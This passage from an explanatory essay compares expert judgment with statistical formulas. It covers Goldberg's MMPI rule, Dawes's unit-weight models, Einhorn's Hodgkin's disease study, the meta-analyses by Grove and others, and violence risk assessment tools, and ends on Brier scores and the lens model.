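where $A$ is the clinician's accuracy with the rule's answers available, $R$ is the rule's own accuracy, $k$ is the share of all cases in which the clinician overrides the rule, and $q$ is the share of those overrides that turn out right. Every good override adds a correct answer and every bad one removes a correct answer, so overriding pays only if more than half of the overrides are right. The clinician in the example starts out with 14 out of 36, or 39%.

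A clinician can therefore do better than the rule by recognizing the cases in which it is probably wrong, even if the clinician's own judgments are no more accurate overall. The MMPI judges had little to help them spot such cases, because they saw the same eleven scores that the rule used. Their confidence probably would not have helped much either. In Leli and Filskov's unaided round, the correlation between experienced psychologists' confidence and their accuracy averaged only .13.

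People still find it hard not to override a rule when they know that it is wrong three times in ten. Rorer observes that even when studies show that other people can't improve on the formula, we still feel that we can allow for the special circumstances of a case. The online notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* says the experts failed because they gave their own judgment too much weight and the statistics too little, an explanation that fits both the psychiatric and the baseball results.

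The position is different when the person has facts that the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study in which Blattberg and Hoch (1990) recommended giving equal weight to the model and the manager, but the managers had inside information.

### How far the result reaches

The Goldberg Rule uses one test to make one diagnosis. The judges never met the patients, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done after an interview. Meehl had also included only patients whose diagnosis was clearly neurosis or clearly psychosis. Clinics most need help with unclear cases, and both the judges and the rule would probably have done worse on those.

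The diagnoses were the opinions of hospital staff. Ordinary mistakes in them would lower the validity of both the judges and the rule, without favoring the rule. A more serious worry is that some staff may have seen the MMPI profile before making the diagnosis. Goldberg marks only three settings, B, D and E, as "uncontaminated," the usual term for an outcome recorded without knowledge of the predictors. The average judge's validity was about .17 in those three and .33 in the other four, while the rule's was .39 and .45. The settings differed in other ways, but if contamination made a difference, it seems to have helped the judges more than the rule, perhaps because hospital staff read profiles much as the judges did.

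Goldberg also chose his rule from many candidates. Testing it on 861 new patients removed the unfair advantage this would have given it, but the search still mattered. Dawes found that adding up all eleven scores with equal weight, each in the direction theory suggested, gave a validity of only .34, slightly below that of the 29 judges' averaged ratings. The best weighted sum fitted to the 861 patients themselves reached .46. Goldberg's five scales therefore did nearly as well as any weighted sum could, but a hospital that picked a formula without doing the research might have gained little over a panel of its own staff.

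The cutoff of 45 suits places where about half the patients are psychotic. If a clinic used the rule on 1,000 patients, only 100 of them psychotic, and it classified about 70% of each group correctly, it would identify 70 of the psychotic patients but also label 270 neurotic patients psychotic. About four in five of its diagnoses of psychosis would be wrong. The clinic would need a higher cutoff, and it could find the right one only by keeping records of its own patients.

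## Hodgkin's disease and graduate admissions: experts supply the facts, formulas combine them

The MMPI judges worked from the scores of a printed questionnaire, so the experiment tested only how well they combined facts. In many fields an expert must also supply the facts, because nobody else would know what to look for. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published a study in which the same experts supplied the facts and combined them, and each task could be scored separately.

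### Three pathologists

Einhorn studied Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was usually fatal at the time. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom later died. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, then gave an overall severity rating. Einhorn used 100 of the cases to work out how the nine ratings related to survival time, and tested the resulting formulas on the other 93.

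*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero. Some had the wrong sign, meaning that patients with worse ratings lived slightly longer. The formulas, which used the same pathologists' ratings of the nine features, had a modest but statistically significant relation to survival. With 93 patients, a correlation of about .20 is enough for significance, so the formulas may have accounted for only a few percent of the differences in survival.

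The pathologists had clearly seen something that mattered, since the formulas used only their ratings. Dawes and colleagues point out that the pathologists could also consider anything on the slide that the nine ratings left out, and their overall ratings still failed to predict survival. One objection is that they were rating severity, whereas Einhorn fitted his formulas to survival time. But it is hard to see what would make one case of a fatal disease more severe than another if not a tendency to kill sooner.

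### The expert as a measuring instrument

Einhorn's formulas rely on pathologists' readings, which are of little use if they depend on who makes them. In *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983) compared nine pathologists and found that they agreed best on whether a biopsy contained nodules and whether it contained a certain type of cell.

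Random disagreement between readers weakens any relation that a feature has with survival. A later study of 88 patients, *CD163 Immunohistochemistry Is Superior to CD68 in Predicting Outcome*, may illustrate this. Five pathologists read two stains that mark immune cells in the tumor, one for the protein CD163 and one for CD68. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored .70 for CD163 and .50 for CD68, and only CD163 was significantly related to overall survival. The difference in agreement may not be the whole explanation, because the stains mark different proteins.

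It also isn't always clear where coding a fact ends and combining facts begins, as Dawes and colleagues admit. A pathologist who reports that the tissue looks disordered as a whole has already combined several impressions. Grove and Meehl raise the same problem about the "anal" character item in Wittman's shock therapy scale. Separate ratings of the traits that make up that character might have worked better, but they say that only a test could show whether they would.

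### Graduate admissions

Dawes tested a formula for combining facts about applicants in his own department, psychology at the University of Oregon. Of the graduate students the department admitted between 1964 and 1967, 111 were still available for study in 1969. That year, professors rated the students they knew well enough on a scale from 5 for "outstanding" to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty. The formula used three facts from the application files: the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard entrance test; the undergraduate grade point average (GPA); and how selective the student's college was.

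When Dawes estimated the weights from half the students and applied them to new cases, the formula's validity was .38. The admissions committee's ratings had a validity of .19, although its members had also seen transcripts and letters of recommendation. *A case study of graduate admissions* (2013), a summary of Dawes's 1971 article by the investment firm Alpha Architect, reports that GPA alone had a validity of .21.

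The committee's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Its rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, and with so few the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.24 to .56. The committee had also admitted these students because it liked them, so its ratings probably covered a narrow range, which lowers a correlation. This selection affects the formula less, because the committee had not picked students by formula. But committee members belonged to the faculty that later rated the students, which may have raised the committee's correlation.

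One dean dismissed the difference between correlations of .4 and .2, writing that "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%. He also asked why anyone assumed the other 84% was predictable, since the applicants were uniformly bright people of about 20 whose careers would depend a good deal on luck.

The formula was more obviously useful for saving work. A cutoff would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. Dawes adopted the cutoff the next year and told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above it. To test it, he secretly included any applicants below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of those applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because others above the cutoff had similar strengths.

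Goldberg later published a revised formula for applicants, the average GRE score plus 100 times the GPA. He advised anyone scoring below 950 not to apply (Dawes and colleagues print "9.50," evidently a slip) and gave the odds of admission for those above it. The secret check showed that a cutoff could reproduce the committee's rejections with little effort, but it couldn't show that the rejections were right, because nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done.

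### Unit weights

Dawes also built a judge model, a formula fitted to the committee's ratings instead of to the students' later success. It had a validity of .25, slightly better than the committee itself. In 1971 he thought the model had captured the committee's sound principles and left out its fatigue and boredom. In his 1972 paper Dawes says he was wrong. He had asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each predictor, so that a higher GPA always counted in an applicant's favor. The assistant made 10,000 for each data set, and on average they did about as well as the judge models.

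Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the finding in 1974. The 1979 article gives these validities:

| Prediction | Judges | Judge models | Random weights | Unit weights | Regression, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
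| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

Unit weights count every predictor equally. Regression estimates the weights from cases with known outcomes, and the last column shows the best result any weights could have achieved on the same cases used to choose them. Dawes calls formulas with statistically optimal weights "proper" and all others "improper." The improper formulas did well even with the ellipses, whose values came from multiplying size, shape and grayness in pairs.

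Unit weights require the predictors to be on a common scale. Suppose one applicant has a GRE score of 750, a GPA of 3.3 and a college rated 3 for selectivity, and another has 680, 3.7 and 4. Adding the raw numbers gives 756.3 and 687.7, so the first applicant ranks higher, but only because GRE scores are large numbers. Now suppose the averages are 680, 3.5 and 3, and the standard deviations (typical distances from the average) are 70, 0.2 and 1. The first applicant is one standard deviation above average on the GRE, one below on GPA and average on selectivity, for a total of 0. The second gets 0, +1 and +1, for a total of 2, and ranks higher.

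The validity of such a total depends on two things: how well each predictor does alone and how much the predictors overlap. For $M$ predictors on a common scale,

$$r_{\text{total}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_M}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)\bar{r}}}$$

where $r_1$ to $r_M$ are the separate validities and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation among the predictors. Take three predictors with validities of .40, .30 and .20 that all correlate .20 with one another. The total has a validity of .90/√4.2, or .44. The best possible weights are .34, .21 and .09, so the first predictor should count almost four times as much as the third. Yet using those weights raises the validity only to .47.

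The loss is small because the two sums rank people in nearly the same order. The validity of any weighted sum equals the best possible validity multiplied by the correlation between that sum and the best one. In this example, that correlation is .94. Wrong weights therefore lower validity by a larger absolute amount when outcomes are highly predictable. Grove and Meehl cite a 1956 paper by McCormack that makes a similar point.

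Mistakes about direction reduce validity much more. Reversing the third predictor lowers it from .44 to .31, and reversing the first instead lowers it to .06. Each predictor must also keep the same direction whatever the values of the others, so a higher GPA must be a good sign at every GRE score.

The predictors shouldn't be negatively correlated with one another either. Dawes compares the sum $X + 2Y$ with $2X + Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, the two sums correlate .80, and if $X$ and $Y$ correlate .50, the sums correlate .93. But if $X$ and $Y$ correlate −.80, the sums are uncorrelated, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

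Unit weights did worst against regression on the MMPI, possibly because some of its scales are negatively correlated once all of them are scored to point toward psychosis. Disturbed patients tend to score high on several scales at once, but some of those scales point toward psychosis and others toward neurosis. The MMPI study also had 861 patients for eleven scores, enough to estimate good weights. Dawes says regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat unit weights on new cases, and the Illinois study had only 90 students for ten predictors.

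Grove and Meehl's findings are compatible with Dawes's recommendation to add up standardized scores with equal weights. In their collection of studies, weighted formulas gave the best results and simple sums of raw scores did not seem to work as well, but raw scores are not on a common scale, so this did not test Dawes's method. Grove and Meehl also write that equal weights do "remarkably well," and that a formula with equal weights will usually work better when moved between two clinics whose best weights differ considerably. Someone with plenty of recorded outcomes should still estimate the weights, while someone with few can add up standardized scores and expect to lose little accuracy.

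### Choosing the facts

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts to look at and at coding them, but bad at combining them. He compared this with chess, where a grand master considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider. The loan officers in a 1976 study by Robert Libby had similar strengths and weaknesses. They asked for five financial ratios and used them to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly, while one of the ratios they had asked for, assets to liabilities, classified about 80% correctly by itself. That comparison is a little unfair if Dawes singled out the ratio after seeing the results.

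Dawes's best-known formula predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Harford (2026) retells the results in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. In a second sample of 27 people, the difference correlated .40 with happiness, although neither frequency was significant alone. The correlation was .81 in a third study, but the couples in it were asked about their happiness after they had kept their tallies, and one woman decided to divorce when she saw hers.

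The three-predictor example shows how much the choice of facts matters. Leaving out the strongest predictor lowers the validity of the total from .44 to .32, a much bigger loss than equal weighting causes. Adding three facts unrelated to the outcome or to the other predictors lowers it to .34, because unit weights count them as heavily as the useful ones. In 1972 Dawes left open when to stop adding weak predictors.

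With enough recorded outcomes, regression can identify which facts on a list don't help predict them, but it cannot supply facts the list omits. Colby, Hoppe and Warnke (1982), in *Hodgkin's Disease*, followed 659 patients at Stanford and found that some biopsy features were related to relapse, but that age, stage and treatment mattered more. Einhorn's nine features therefore left out much of what affects a patient's prospects, and no weighting could have made up for the omission. Doctors later adopted a simple count of seven adverse factors. ESMO's *Hasenclever Index for Hodgkin's Disease* explains that researchers chose the seven because they had similar independent effects, which is when equal weights work best. They include low blood albumin, low hemoglobin and being male, and none describes how a biopsy looks. The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts should sometimes hand their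 cases to a formula that a bright eight-year-old could calculate, but they add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

Sometimes there is no outcome to check predictions against. Dawes imagines a department that wants to admit students who will eventually fulfill themselves as professionals, which nobody can measure for 20 years, if at all. He suggests adding up test scores, grades and letters anyway, because each is probably positively related to that outcome. This would at least treat every applicant alike, but if one of those assumptions is wrong, the department will never have the data to discover it.

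In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should do and had ballistics experts rate the available ones on three counts: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Because the policymakers could not agree on the weights, the psychologists made them equal. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. But the two risks turned out to be almost the same thing, so equal weights counted injury about twice as heavily as stopping power, which nobody had decided to do.

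## What the meta-analyses found from 2000 to 2025

Meehl could review the evidence study by study in 1954 because there were at most 20 comparisons. By the 1990s there were well over a hundred, on subjects from bankruptcy to psychiatric diagnosis. William Grove, Meehl's colleague at Minnesota, and four co-authors pooled them in a 2000 meta-analysis. The figures people cite for the formula's advantage usually come from that paper.

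### One scale for 136 studies

Grove and his co-authors looked for studies, published in English since the 1920s, that tested both a human and a mechanical prediction of people's behavior or health. They found 136 studies with 617 comparisons. The judges ranged from people with perhaps no more than a high school education to highly specialized doctors. The mechanical methods ranged from a single cutoff on one measurement to pattern-recognition programs.

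Grove's team converted hit rates and validities to one scale before subtracting. For hit rates the difference between the two methods is

$$d = \arcsin\sqrt{p_F} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_C}$$

and for validities it is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_F}{1-r_F} - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_C}{1-r_C}$$

where $F$ stands for the formula and $C$ for the clinician. A positive $d$ means that the formula was more accurate. The purpose of the conversion is to make the margin of error depend on the number of cases and not on how accurate the predictions were. A study with many comparisons counted only once, through the median of its differences.

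Grove's team treated any difference smaller than 0.1 as a tie. For a clinician who is right half the time, 0.1 is ten percentage points. At higher accuracy it is fewer, such as about seven points for a clinician who is right 80% of the time.

The gaps vary a lot among the older studies. Sarbin's equation for predicting grades led the counselors by 0.02 for women and 0.12 for men, while Wittman's shock therapy scale led the psychiatrists by 0.38. The Goldberg Rule led the average judge by 0.18 if we use validities but by only 0.08 if we use hit rates, so the best-known experiment in the field counts as either a win for the rule or a tie, depending on the measure.

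| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula ahead by at least 0.1 | 63 | 46% |
| Difference smaller than 0.1 | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician ahead by at least 0.1 | 8 | 6% |

(A preview that Grove and Meehl published in 1996 has 64 wins for the formula, 64 ties and 8 wins for the clinicians.) We can also estimate the median from the table. If we rank the 136 studies from the formula's biggest lead to the clinicians' biggest lead, the median falls between the 68th and the 69th. The first 63 are wins for the formula, so those two are the fifth and sixth ties, and the formula's median lead was probably just under 0.1. That is about nine percentage points over a clinician who is right half the time.

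Some of these results must be due to luck. Suppose every study had 50 cases, the two methods' errors were unrelated, and the formula's true lead was 0.09 everywhere. We would then expect about 63 wins for the formula, 69 ties and 4 wins for clinicians, which is close to what Grove's team found. So the mix of wins and ties doesn't have to reflect differences in expert skill between fields. But luck can't explain the whole spread. Wittman's study had 343 patients, and its gap between the two methods was about ten times as large as chance would typically produce.

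Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but found none. The eight studies that favored clinicians had no subject or profession in common. If the two methods were equally accurate, more than eight studies should have favored clinicians by chance alone.

### What changed the result

The clinicians' experience and years of education made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The kind of formula mattered somewhat more. Formulas in which the meaning of one fact depended on another beat clinicians by a wider margin than simple sums did, but nearly all of the extra margin came from Goldberg's MMPI study. Without that study, the difference was about two percentage points in the hit rate.

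The effect of extra information is harder to assess. Grove and Meehl think clinicians tied the formula as often as they did partly because they had facts the formula lacked. Interviews, however, seem to have done more harm than good. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, note that clinicians in Grove's meta-analysis did worse relative to the formula when they had interview data. Sarbin's counselors had also gained nothing measurable from their interviews.

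Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published the next large meta-analysis in 2006. They searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. The most rigorous of these yielded 48 comparisons, in which statistical methods were 13% more accurate. If that is a relative gain, a formula would be right about 68 people in 100 where a clinician was right about 60. The result is close to Grove's but does not independently confirm it, because the two teams searched much of the same literature.

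Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical methods "not overwhelming" and asked for "more temperance on both sides." They found a smaller gap between clinicians and statistical methods when the clinicians knew the base rate (how common the outcome was). This fits the parole and psychiatric studies, where predicting the more common outcome every time was often hard to beat.

### Holt's objection

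The base-rate finding lends some support to Robert Holt, a psychologist at New York University and for decades the best-known critic of Meehl's conclusion. Holt first argued in 1958 that the early reviews had included unfair comparisons. Researchers often gave clinicians material that the clinicians had not chosen and asked them to predict something they had never studied, while the person who built the formula had worked out from past cases how the facts related to the outcome. Holt called what these clinicians did "naive" clinical prediction. He thought a formula should be compared with a "sophisticated" clinician who had learned what the outcome required and had tried out the method on earlier cases.

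Counting more studies doesn't answer this objection if they are all unfair in the same way. The answer has to come from studies that gave people the chance to learn. Rorer and Goldberg's judges still did worse than the rule after all their practice on MMPI profiles, but a newer experiment had a different result. Viljoen and colleagues describe how Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) recruited laypeople online, gave them short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend. The laypeople did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. They had learned after each of their 50 predictions whether it was right. When Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment without that feedback, the risk tools did clearly better than the people.

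Holt was therefore right that the conditions of the comparison matter and that most studies did not give clinicians the best possible ones. It is less clear that this strengthens the case for clinicians' judgment in practice. A psychiatrist who predicts violence seldom learns whether it occurred, let alone before seeing the next patient, so the "naive" comparison may reflect ordinary work fairly accurately.

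### The evidence on crime

The argument has had its most serious consequences in predicting crime. In the 1983 death penalty case *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the American Psychiatric Association asked the US Supreme Court to stop psychiatrists from testifying that a defendant would be dangerous in the long term. The best available estimate was that such predictions were right at most one time in three. The Court refused, comparing the request to asking it to "disinvent the wheel." In a later Texas case, a psychiatrist testified that a defendant was dangerous although the two had not met for 18 years. The death sentence stood, despite a brief from the American Psychological Association arguing that structured tools had a "modest advantage" over such opinions.

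Researchers who make that argument commonly cite the meta-analyses by Grove and Ægisdóttir, but each included no more than ten studies on offending. In 2021, Viljoen and colleagues found nine reviews that compared judgment with tools or formulas for predicting crime. The reviews agreed that judgment was less accurate, but Viljoen's team rated 41 of the 46 underlying studies it could check (89%) as having a high risk of bias. About two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier.

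Only 15 of the 46 studies recorded anyone's actual opinion about risk. In 19, the researchers inferred it from a legal or administrative decision, such as whether a board released a prisoner. This is a poor substitute, because a judge may keep a low-risk man in prison because his crime was serious, or release a high-risk one because the jail is full. Other studies used a general prognosis, or whether the patient had finished treatment.

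The clinicians were also at a disadvantage because most of their judgments came from real practice. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient will attack someone tries to prevent it, for instance with closer supervision, and if this works, the study records a wrong prediction. In the studies that used tools, researchers had filled them in only for research, so a high score never led anyone to intervene.

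The formulas also had an unfair advantage, because in nine of the ten studies that compared judgment with a statistical model, nobody had cross-validated the model by testing it on new cases. Viljoen and colleagues cite a 1994 reanalysis by Douglas Mossman, in which models had an average AUC of .89 on the cases used to build them and .71 on new ones. An expert with an AUC of .75 would be well below the first average but above the second.

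These faults don't show that clinicians are better than formulas, and Viljoen's team still expected the tools to predict better. Viljoen is an author of a risk tool for adolescents, but none of the 46 studies used it and she earns nothing from its sale. The team concluded that the question needed new research, and registered their plan for a new meta-analysis in advance so that they couldn't adjust the method to suit the results.

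Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, analyzed 31 studies that directly compared a tool with unaided judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools were significantly more accurate at predicting violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind. They were still more accurate after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias, and the result held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending.

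Comparing tools and judgment within the same studies removes the main weakness of the earlier reviews, which had mostly compared tools in one set of studies with judgment in another. With so many judgments, however, even a small difference would be statistically significant, so significance shows that the tools' lead is real, not that it is large. Even a good tool makes many mistakes. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples by Seena Fazel and colleagues, only 41% of the people whom violence tools classified as high risk went on to be violent, while 91% of those classified as low risk did not. A judge who detained everyone classified as high risk would therefore detain more people who would not have been violent than people who would.

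### Doctors' prognoses

The strongest recent evidence that clinicians can match statistical models comes from medicine. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors' predictions of how patients would fare with those of statistical models. The median AUC was .73 for the models and .71 for the doctors. Of the 124 comparisons tested for statistical significance, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favored the models and 35 favored the doctors.

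This result is very different from Grove's 63 to 8. Part of the contrast comes from scoring. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues counted a tie whenever a difference was not statistically significant, and small studies produce many ties under that rule. The scoring can't explain why doctors won more comparisons than they lost. One likely reason is that a doctor at the bedside has information the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks or how they responded to treatment that morning. The model may also have come from a different hospital with different patients.

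The studies in the review were poor, with 39 of the 41 at high risk of bias. The 124 comparisons came from only 29 of the studies, so a few large ones may have had a lot of influence. Still, the review is good reason not to assume that clinicians outperform actuarial methods as often in modern medicine as they did in Grove's collection.

In the four studies that compared calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates, the models did better than the doctors. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of dying within a year and 20 of them die. The doctor may have ranked those patients correctly against all the others, which is all that an AUC measures, but the estimate was twice the actual rate. Calibration matters most when a patient has to weigh the risk of an operation against the risk of going without it, whereas a ranking is enough to decide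 who gets the last intensive care bed.

### Missing studies and tied ones

Meta-analysts can only count the studies they find. Journals might have been more willing to publish a win for the formula than a result that showed little difference, although once Meehl's conclusion was accepted, a clear win for clinicians would have been more newsworthy. Even if the formula won none of the missing studies, clinicians would need to have won 55 of them by at least 0.1 to match its total. That is almost seven times as many clinician wins as Grove's team found in studies spanning 70 years. Missing studies could easily have made the formula's typical lead look somewhat larger than it is, but they are unlikely to have reversed it.

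Grove's team also left out studies that reported no significant difference between the two methods but did not report the accuracy of each. Most of these would probably have been ties, so the true share of ties is likely higher than 48%.

A better documented problem arises when designers test their own tools. Palo Alto University's guide for forensic psychologists, *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, describes a 2013 meta-analysis by Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel. They found that violence risk tools appeared about twice as accurate in studies that had a designer among their authors as in independent studies. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed a conflict of interest. Designers may use their own tools more carefully, but a hospital that buys one should expect results closer to those in the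 independent studies.

Grove and Meehl argued that a tie between a formula and a clinician should count in the formula's favor, because a formula usually costs less. If ties count this way, the formula wins 128 of the 136 studies, or 94%, which is the basis for the claim that formulas nearly always win.

The argument works well for a university that pays a committee to read thousands of files only to predict grades. It is weaker for a psychiatrist who has to see the patient anyway to treat them, since making a prediction at the end of the appointment takes almost no extra time. Some tools also need a trained person to rate each item, which can take as long as forming an opinion.

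An expert who is only as accurate as a formula may still be worth keeping. Suppose an expert and a formula each have a validity of .40, and their predictions correlate .50 with each other. If we put the predictions on the same scale and average them, the equation for unit weights gives a validity of .46, which is higher than either alone because some of the expert's errors cancel some of the formula's. Whether the improvement is worth an expert's salary depends on the decision. Someone must also average the predictions by rule, which Melton's counselors did not do.

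### Structured professional judgment

Since the 1990s, many psychologists who assess the risk of violence have used a method that falls between clinical and actuarial prediction. In structured professional judgment, a tool lists factors that research has linked to violence, and the assessor rates each one. The HCR-20, one of the most widely used tools, has 20 factors, including past violence and problems with drugs or alcohol. The assessor then considers how much each factor matters in this case, works out what might lead the person to violence, and decides whether the risk is low, moderate or high. The tool has no cutoffs and no formula for adding up the ratings.

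Researchers often add up the item ratings anyway, with equal weights, to compare this mechanical score with the assessor's final rating. Chevalier (2017) did this for 69 samples with 10,871 people and found that the two predicted reoffending about equally well. The final rating also added some information beyond the total, since among people with the same total, a higher final rating was associated with nearly twice the odds of reoffending.

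Human judgment did much better here than in the Hodgkin's disease study, in which the pathologists' overall ratings predicted nothing. One likely explanation is that someone who has just rated 20 factors, most of which point the same way, will mostly rank people by how many are present. The final decision is then close to a simple count, but the assessor can still adjust for something the list leaves out. If so, the method works because it keeps the assessor close to the formula, and its success is little evidence of how well the same person would judge without the list.

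Most comparisons with actuarial tools have found little difference. *What Works! A Meta-Analysis of General Risk Prediction Instruments* (French, 2021) pooled 263 studies of general reoffending, with more than a million people, and found the two approaches comparable. (Across all the studies, risk assessments were less accurate for Black and Hispanic people than for white people.) The meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues, which covered violence, sexual offending and crime in general, also found no significant difference between the two.

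Sexual offending may be an exception. In 2009 Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon published a meta-analysis of 118 samples with more than 45,000 offenders. According to *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism*, a 2026 review, actuarial tools were the most accurate, followed by structured judgment and then unaided judgment. Few of the studies tested two methods on the same people, so differences between samples may explain part of that ranking.

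Supporters of structured judgment say its main advantage is the extra information it provides, rather than its accuracy. An actuarial score gives a court a number, whereas a structured assessment also describes what might provoke the person to violence and what could be done about it. That information is reasonable to want, but there is little evidence that risk assessment tools improve treatment plans or reduce violence. Viljoen and colleagues, citing work from 2018, describe the results as scarce and variable.

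The order of the steps also seems to matter. Assessors who rate the factors first and then decide do about as well as a count of the factors. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon also looked at assessors who started from an actuarial score and adjusted it when they thought the case called for it. Their adjustments tended to make the predictions worse.

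## Why expert judgment loses to formulas: inconsistency, wrong weights and poor feedback

The assessors who adjusted an actuarial score did worse than the score itself, though they could have matched it by leaving it unchanged. Part of the reason is arithmetic, and it applies to anyone who predicts from a file.

### Identical files

Recht starts with people whose files are identical in every recorded respect. Let $q$ be the share of them who go on to reoffend, and suppose a forecaster gives each of them the same probability $p$ of reoffending. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not, so lower is better. Those who reoffend each add $(1-p)^2$ to the total and the others each add $p^2$. The average is

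$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only if $p = q$, so the best forecast is the group's own outcome rate. If 30% of the group reoffend, a forecast of 30% scores 0.21, while forecasts of 10% and 50% both score 0.25. A caseload consists of many such groups, and the best forecaster gives each group its own rate.

Hit rates lead to a similar result, as in the case of the 100 parolees with identical files. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of score determines which procedure is best.

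The proof covers every way of thinking about a file, including a clinician's reading of a whole profile, because people with identical files also have identical profiles. But a formula used in practice only estimates the groups' rates, and Recht lists several ways the estimates can go wrong. The builder may have recorded too few facts, or so many that no stable pattern emerges. Data may be missing, or the population may change. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. If a group's rate has fallen from 50% to 30% and the formula still predicts 50%, its average squared error is 0.25, and an expert who guesses 35% does better, with 0.2125.

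Experts differ from formulas in another way, because they do not always give identical files identical probabilities. If $\bar{p}$ is an expert's average forecast for a group and $y$ is the result, the average Brier score becomes

$$q(1-q) + (\bar{p}-q)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,y)$$

The second term is the penalty for being wrong on average. The third is the penalty for noise, meaning forecasts that vary when the files do not. An expert who randomly says 10% for half the group and 50% for the other half is right on average but scores 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%. Only the last term can improve the score, by lowering it when the expert gives higher probabilities to the people who reoffend. Since everyone in the group has an identical file, the expert can do that reliably only with private information.

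### Copying the judge

Noise is the easier of the two penalties to demonstrate, because a researcher can remove it from an expert's predictions without knowing any outcomes. Goldberg did this with the 29 judges of the MMPI profiles. He fitted a judge model, a weighted sum of the eleven test scores, to each judge's ratings, then checked both the judge and the model against the hospital diagnoses.

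The models of 25 of the 29 judges were more accurate than the judges. The average validity was .31 for the models and .28 for the judges, and none of the four judges who beat their models did so by more than .01. Goldberg also tested the models on new cases. When he built each model from 123 profiles and tested it on the other 738, 79% of the models beat their judges. When he used only 86 profiles to build them, 72% did. The results varied between hospitals. At one, all 29 models beat their judges, but at another the average validity was .20 for the judges and only .13 for the models.

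Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days." Boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction make a clinician rate the same profile differently from one occasion to the next, and these random differences can only lower accuracy. A model of the clinician applies his usual weights every time. Goldberg thought such a model would be useful to, for example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who seldom learns what became of the callers and so lacks the outcomes needed to build an actuarial formula.

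His data allow a check on this explanation. Averaging the 29 judges' ratings should cancel most of the random variation, leaving little for a model to remove. The averaged ratings had a validity of .35 and a model of them had a validity of .33, so the model no longer helped.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the judges disagreed. The equation for the validity of an equally weighted total also applies to judges' ratings. For the average of 29 judges to reach .35 when a typical judge reaches .28, the ratings of any two judges must correlate about .6. Two judges with that correlation would disagree nearly three times in ten about which of two randomly chosen patients was more psychotic. The judges all had the same eleven numbers, so private information can't explain the disagreement.

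### The lens model

Wrong weights and inconsistency both lower an expert's accuracy, and an equation from the 1960s separates them. It belongs to the lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, the outcome and the expert's judgment both depend on the same recorded facts, which psychologists call cues, and the expert is accurate to the extent that both depend on them in the same way. The expert's validity is

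$$r = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

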